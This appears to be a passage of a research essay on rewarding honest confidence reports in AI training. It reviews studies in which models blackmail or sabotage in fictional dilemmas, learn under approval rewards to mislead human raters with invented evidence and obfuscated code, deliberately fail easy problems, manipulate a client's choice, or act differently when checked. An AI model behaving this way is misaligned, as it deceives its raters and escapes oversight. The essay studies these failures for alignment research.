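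The argument fails when lying about the discarded option improves the score, as it does under symmetric scores, because training then rewards the extra computation. Discarded shows also differ from aired ones, so a network trained on audience figures only for promising shows may forecast poor ones badly even if it has no incentive to lie.

The best studies of whether good behaviour carries over from checked cases to unchecked ones concern conduct other than forecasting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training it on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced misconduct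 to about 3%.

Another set of examples, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, was far less like the test. Training on it matched the best results from test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Training on the test-like examples had improved the test score without reducing misconduct on separate audits. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

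Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text when safety training covers a situation thinly. Claude 4's safety training was mostly ordinary chat, and it had not prepared the model to act through software tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chat exercises, even though the model never needed to use the tools, sped up improvement on the dilemmas. By analogy, a trainer who wants honest advice on untestable designs should vary the checked questions widely, and should expect the assistant to fall back elsewhere on whatever level of confidence its original text made natural.

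The analogy is loose, since these experiments measured misconduct rather than stated probabilities, and most used imitation instead of rewards. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting rewards in exercises that encourage it. If the checked cases reward exaggeration, that habit can also carry over to unchecked ones.

Later reports from 2026 disagree about how reliably training carries over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In December, however, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training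 often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training can evidently carry over for failures that researchers can measure, but it remains open whether it does so where nobody can check the answer. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a policy may also behave differently where it recognises a check, and not always for the better.

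### What stronger optimisation favours

Defenders of the theorems can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the theorems identify the behaviour that stronger optimisation favours. The formula for training with a drift penalty supports this argument. If the trainer lowers β from 0.05 to 0.01, so that reward counts for more, the proportion of honest messages under the share sale rises from 38% to 96%. With the rater who matches stated confidence, the proportion falls from 2% to almost nothing. More samples have a similar effect, because they make rare messages more likely to appear and small advantages easier to distinguish from noise.

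Under the firm threshold, the share stays at 20% for every value of β. The impossibility theorems describe ties of this kind, and more training under the same reward can't resolve them in favour of honesty. Honesty about a discarded option has to come from the starting model or carry over from checked cases.

The reply gives the direction of change but not its speed, and it assumes that the policy sometimes produces the higher-reward message. One of Tan and colleagues' mathematics models moved so far in that direction that it learned to fail almost every easy problem. An assistant that is honest only because its trainer stopped early, or kept it close to a candid starting model, could lose that honesty if trained longer on the same reward.

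## What models trained on raters' judgements have done

The theorems show which reports a reward favours, but only experiments can show which of those reports training produces. The cleanest test uses very simple learning programs that report numbers. Studies of language models are closer to practice, and they train models with different rewards, including rewards for the rater's approval, the accuracy of a reader's forecast and the correctness of the rater's verdict.

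### Simulated advisers under random and predictable choices

Before their study of proxies, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) trained advisers under both kinds of decision rule in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. A client must choose one of two urns. Two thirds of the balls are red in a red-type urn and one third in a blue-type urn, and the client wants a red-type urn. The client starts with a prior probability that each urn is red-type. An adviser privately draws a ball from one urn, notes its colour, puts it back and reports a new probability for each urn. If there are several advisers, each revises the previous report. The client then picks an urn and learns its type, but nobody learns the type of the other urn. The client pays each adviser the logarithmic score of its report minus the score of the report before it.

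Each adviser is a table of twelve weights that turns its input into a report. Policy-gradient updates adjust the weights to increase the adviser's reward.

Under the random rule, the client picks the better-looking urn with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and divides the payments by the probability of the urn it picked. The advisers learned to report almost exactly what the laws of probability prescribe. In groups of 3 to 15 advisers, the mean squared error of the final report fell close to zero, and the reports were about as accurate as those of a single adviser who saw every ball. The client still did a little worse than an ideal reasoner, because it picked the worse-looking urn one time in ten. A client can pick that urn less often, but Wang (2023) notes in the thesis *Decision Markets Implementations* that the client's worst-case loss then grows, because it has to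 multiply the payments for that urn by a larger factor.

Wang and Pfeiffer also trained advisers for a client who always picks the better-looking urn. In most runs, a lone adviser still learned to report accurately, even though manipulation would have earned it more. In others, it learned to understate one urn's chances after drawing a red ball from the other. The outcome depended on the adviser's starting weights.

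This lie can earn the adviser more than an honest report. Suppose the priors are 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.7 for urn 2, and the adviser draws a red ball from urn 1, which raises that urn's probability to 2/3. If the adviser reports honestly, the client picks urn 2, and the adviser earns nothing because it hasn't changed the forecast for that urn. If it instead reports 0.6 for urn 2, the client picks urn 1 and the adviser earns about 0.057 on average. The client's chance of success falls only from 0.70 to 0.67.

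A blue ball from urn 1 is just as informative. It lowers that urn's probability to 1/3, and the adviser would again earn about 0.057 if the client picked urn 1. But to get the client to pick it, the adviser has to lower its report for urn 2 from 0.7 to below 1/3. Until then, the client still picks urn 2, and the adviser loses up to 0.28 for the false forecast. After a red ball, this loss never exceeds 0.003. Gradient updates change the report in small steps, so they can get past the small loss but not the large one. In the simulations, advisers learned to understate the other urn's probability only after red balls, and Wang and Pfeiffer give the same explanation.

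This helps to explain why manipulation and good decisions went together. In the example, the lie that training can find leaves the client 3 percentage points worse off, while the one it misses would leave the client 37 points worse off. A language model may have less of this protection against large lies, because it can go from calling a fix promising to calling it hopeless in a single message, without trying the degrees of pessimism in between.

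With three advisers and a predictable client, the first adviser learned to overstate both urns' chances, and the later two corrected the overstatement. The final reports were accurate, and the client chose about as well as under the random rule, but the first adviser received most of the payment.

The first adviser exaggerates because the client picks the urn with the higher final forecast. Suppose each urn has a 0.5 probability of being red-type, the first adviser knows nothing more, and a second adviser draws a ball from one urn at random. If the ball is red, the client picks that urn, which is red-type with probability 2/3. If it is blue, the client picks the other urn, which is red-type with probability 1/2. The chosen urn is therefore red-type 58.3% of the time. Since the client scores forecasts only for the chosen urn, the first adviser does better by reporting 0.583 for both urns than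 by honestly reporting 0.5.

The same effect could arise in code review. Suppose an assistant gives each of many fixes a 0.7 chance of working, and a reviewer's check passes every working fix and half of the broken ones. About 82% of the merged fixes then work. If the trainer scores only merged fixes, and the stated number doesn't affect the reviewer, the assistant gets the highest average score by stating 0.82. Weighted random audits would include the rejected fixes in the average and make 0.7 the best report again.

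These simulations are good evidence that gradient training follows the incentives in the theorems when small steps can reach the higher-scoring report. They are weaker evidence that predictable decisions are safe, because the later advisers had their own information and were rewarded for correcting the first, whereas an assistant advising a rater usually has no one to correct it.

### Approval as the reward

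Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an approval reward with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In a reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In a programming task, another model wrote solutions to algorithm problems.

People were too expensive to use in training, so the researchers used substitutes. For reading, they tried two reward models. One was task-specific and fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was general and fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' outputs. For programming, they rewarded a solution for passing the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The correlation between this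 reward and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs for 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
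|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely changed.

A verdict reward averages one minus the raters' error rate, so the error rates also give what it would have averaged on the same outputs. Training with the task-specific reward raised approval but lowered this average from 0.571 to 0.415, which is below the 0.5 expected if raters had flipped a coin.

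After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. One faulty program from the trained model passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being careless.

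Wen and colleagues also report that people became more confident in their wrong verdicts, but the way they paid the raters weakens this finding. A programming rater who claimed full confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. A rater who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 for a correct verdict and $2 for a wrong one. Someone who believed a program had a 0.7 chance of being right would therefore average $6.60 by claiming certainty and $3.40 by claiming 75%. The researchers chose this scheme to discourage raters from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

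An appendix reports an experiment in which they rewarded the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test, instead of for raters' approval. People then judged outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less than under the approval reward. On the reading task, however, the model's arguments, which the reward did not cover, were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure". With programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

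This comparison is strong evidence that the approval reward, rather than reinforcement learning as such, caused the misleading behaviour. An approval reward can favour misleading the rater, and a reward for the model's own correctness gives it no reason to help the rater. A verdict reward, which depends on whether the rater judges correctly, might avoid both problems, but Wen and colleagues did not train a model with one.

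Some of the effect may come from the setup. The programming reward used only two tests, so training was bound to favour programs that pass simple tests, whether or not they pass the rest. For the reading task, the listed training inputs include the question and the two answers but not the passage. Without the passage, the model would have had little room to become more accurate, although some of its arguments do quote it. The models were also small and dated from 2023. But Kenton and colleagues later found the same split between reward and correctness in mathematics, where an AI judge gave the approval.

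Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on the model trained for approval. This result is compatible with Turner's view that training can reinforce a behaviour without giving the model a matching goal, though one failed detector can't establish it.

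### Accurate forecasts as the reward

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with a reward based on readers' forecasts. The model rarely expressed graded confidence at first, so the reward had little to reinforce. The researchers therefore sampled eight paragraphs on each question and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. They trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs before starting reinforcement learning.

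No people took part in the training. Claude read paragraphs and gave forecasts, and two smaller networks learned to imitate it. One listed the answers a paragraph offered, and the other gave each answer a probability. The second network judged each answer separately, so its probabilities didn't have to add up to 1. This created a loophole, because if the simulated reader gave two rival answers a probability of 1 each, the model would get a perfect logarithmic score whichever was right.

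The trainers closed the loophole by deducting λ times the gap between the total probability and 1. They proved that any λ above 1 makes the combined score strictly proper. Multiplying every probability by Z, where Z is greater than 1, raises the logarithmic score by ln Z. This is always less than Z − 1, and the deduction is λ(Z − 1), so inflating the probabilities always lowers the combined score. They set λ to 5 in training.

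The table shows results on trivia questions, with calibration error measured from the readers' confidence.

| Training | Simulated readers: accuracy, calibration error | Human readers: accuracy, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for paragraphs with the correct answer | 63.3%, 0.367 | 59.6%, 0.404 |
| Imitation of merged paragraphs only | 61.0%, 0.166 | 57.4%, 0.163 |
| Imitation, then reward for readers' forecasts | 64.7%, 0.108 | 60.1%, 0.116 |

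Compared with the reward for correct answers, the full method cut human readers' calibration error from 0.404 to 0.116 with no loss of accuracy. But most of that difference came from teaching the model to state its confidence at all. The model in the first row never stated its confidence, and readers treated everything it wrote as certain, so its calibration error is the share of its answers that were wrong. The middle row is a fairer baseline for the full method's reward. Compared with that row, the reward lowered the error by 0.047 with human readers, where the two uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and by 0.058 with simulated readers, where they don't.

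The human readers were also unusually well suited to the method. The researchers told them to ignore what they already knew and to take the paragraphs literally. They hired fifteen people who had done well on a test, then dropped five whose answers later diverged from Claude's, so the remaining ten were partly selected for reading as Claude does. Even so, the correlation between their confidence and Claude's was only 0.63 on paragraphs from the fully trained model. The experiment is good evidence that a strictly proper score works when readers take advice at face value. It didn't test readers who discount advice, for whom the same kind of score can favour exaggeration.

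The benefit partly carried over to unfamiliar subjects. With simulated readers, calibration error was 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on specialist biomedical questions. Rewarding correct answers instead gave errors of 0.439 and 0.620. Only 39% of the biomedical answers were right, so the remaining error there is almost certainly overconfidence. A trainer could therefore have carried over much of the honesty learned on labelled questions to harder ones, but the model's confidence was least reliable where its answers were least accurate.

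### Correct verdicts as the reward

Shu and colleagues come closest to a verdict reward. Their hints help people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. To build a simulator of raters, they collected 21,263 verdicts from 2,452 volunteers on 2,712 texts, half written by AI. Each combination of text and hint got about four verdicts. The simulator consists of five small networks that use a frozen language model's internal representation of the text and hint. It correctly predicted 71.0% of individual verdicts on new texts. People disagree even when they see the same text and hint, so always predicting the majority verdict for each combination would have been right for only 72.9% of the collected verdicts.

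The researchers then trained hint-writers on separate texts, with four different training signals, and tested the hints on new participants.

| Training signal for the hints | Participants' estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct verdicts from the simulator of human raters | 63.7% |
| Correct verdicts from a simulator of AI raters | 55.1% |
| Correctness of the model's own verdict | 54.6% |
| Preferences of an AI judge | 51.0% |

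The second row shows a risk of replacing human raters with a model. An AI rater was right 76.4% of the time when given the untrained hints that had left people near chance. It could evidently recognise AI writing without much help, so its verdicts were a poor guide to which hints people needed.

The model in the third row gave correct verdicts 85.7% of the time, but participants who received its hints did barely better than chance. Even with the best hints, participants' accuracy was 22 points below that model's. Every participant received hints, so how much they helped compared with having none is unknown.

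The format barred hints from stating a verdict, but Shu and colleagues remark that a hint's wording can still imply one. In their example, an AI-written post about a new job includes the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint can describe this either as a neatly balanced emotional contrast, which suggests a machine wrote it, or as informal emotive language, which suggests a person did.

They looked for such cues in the untrained hints by searching for words like "polished" and "typo". On AI-written texts, people were right 65.3% of the time when the hint's wording suggested an AI and 37.3% when it suggested a person. The researchers acknowledge that the texts also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But the simulator learned from these verdicts, so a hint-writer could raise its reward by using words that imply the right author.

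The results fit this explanation. Accuracy on AI-written texts rose from 48.2% with the hints trained on simulated AI raters to 60.7% with the best hints, while accuracy on human-written texts rose only from 61.8% to 66.6%. Untrained hints had often pointed towards a human author regardless of who wrote the text, so the gain was largest for AI-written texts, where there was more misleading wording to correct. In the published examples, the trained hints for AI-written texts mention "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals", while one for a human-written text mentions "grammatical awkwardness".

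A verdict reward does not favour explanations over coded recommendations, so the argument from Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem would lead us to expect this behaviour. However, a hint can imply an answer and also point to a real difference in the writing. Researchers could separate these effects by showing people the hints without the texts. If people could still name the author, the hints would be working as recommendations. Researchers could also test whether people judge new texts better after the hints are removed. Shu and colleagues report only the opposite check, on their simulator. Its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.8% when it was given the texts without the hints.

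### What the logarithm changes

Shu and colleagues train with a reward of 1 + ln q, where q is the simulated share of people who reach the correct verdict. They point out that, for a given text, this reward ranks hints in the same order as plain accuracy. That holds when the truth is fixed, but when the assistant is unsure of the truth, the logarithm makes the expected reward highest when the share of raters reaching each verdict equals the probability the assistant gives that verdict.

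Suppose the assistant believes with probability p that an AI wrote the text, and its hint leads a share h of people to say so. If an AI did write it, q is h. Otherwise q is 1 − h. The average reward is

1 + p ln h + (1 − p) ln(1 − h).

The slope of this expression is p/h − (1 − p)/(1 − h), which is positive when h is below p, zero when h equals p, and negative when h is above p. An assistant with a belief of 0.7 therefore does best when exactly 70% of people say "AI", whereas under the plain verdict reward it does best by persuading everyone.

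| Share of people who say "AI" | Average logarithmic reward | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 100% | −0.80 | 0.70 |

The last row uses the floor of −5 that the trainers put on the reward. The floor changes the best hint only for beliefs within about 0.01 of certainty.

The logarithmic reward thus lowers expected accuracy by 12 percentage points, but it produces a split that reflects the assistant's doubt. The loss matters if one person decides each case. If many people vote, accuracy barely falls, because the majority still votes "AI" and is right 70% of the time. The size of the majority also shows the organiser how sure the assistant was.

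The difference probably mattered little in this experiment, because the hints weren't very persuasive. If an assistant is 85% sure and its strongest hint convinces only 65% of people, both rewards favour a stronger hint. The two rewards conflict only when the assistant can persuade more people than its confidence justifies, which becomes more likely as models become more persuasive.

The training algorithm may also have cancelled the effect. Shu and colleagues used GRPO with its usual division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four identical strong hints, which lead 99% of people to say "AI", and four identical mild ones, which lead 70% to say it. The division gives the strong hints an advantage of +1 if an AI wrote the text and −1 if a person did, however large the gap in reward. At a belief of 0.7 that an AI wrote it, their average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4,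 so the updates favour the strong hints even though the logarithmic reward favours the mild ones. The trained model may therefore have learned something closer to maximising plain accuracy. Shu and colleagues suggest comparing the two rewards directly in future work, but the comparison would need to leave out the division to show the logarithm's effect.

### Verdict rewards with and without audits

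None of these four experiments compares verdict rewards with and without random audits on the same task. The three studies of language models had answers for every question, so an audit would have revealed nothing new. Wang and Pfeiffer hid the outcome of the option not taken, but they randomised the client's choice instead of the checks, and they paid advisers for forecasts instead of verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues trained an auditor but ran the correct tests on every program.

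The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used would suit such a comparison because each has a full set of tests. Researchers could hide the test results for rejected programs during training and still use them to measure honesty afterwards.

For a plain verdict reward, the theory predicts only a modest benefit from audits. Suppose a merged program earns 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and every rejected program earns 0.5. An assistant that gives a program a 0.7 chance of working then gains 0.2 on average from getting it merged. Suppose the trainer instead audits 10% of rejections and replaces the constant 0.5 with a reward of 10 for each audited rejection that proves correct. A rejection of the same program then earns 0.3 on average, so the gain from merging is 0.4. The audits double the incentive, but under both schemes the assistant does best to get a program merged exactly when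 it thinks the program has more than a 0.5 chance of working.

The benefit should be larger when the trainer also scores the assistant's stated probability. An experiment could test this by training four assistants, one for each combination of audits or no audits and scoring or no scoring, and comparing what they say about the programs that reviewers reject.
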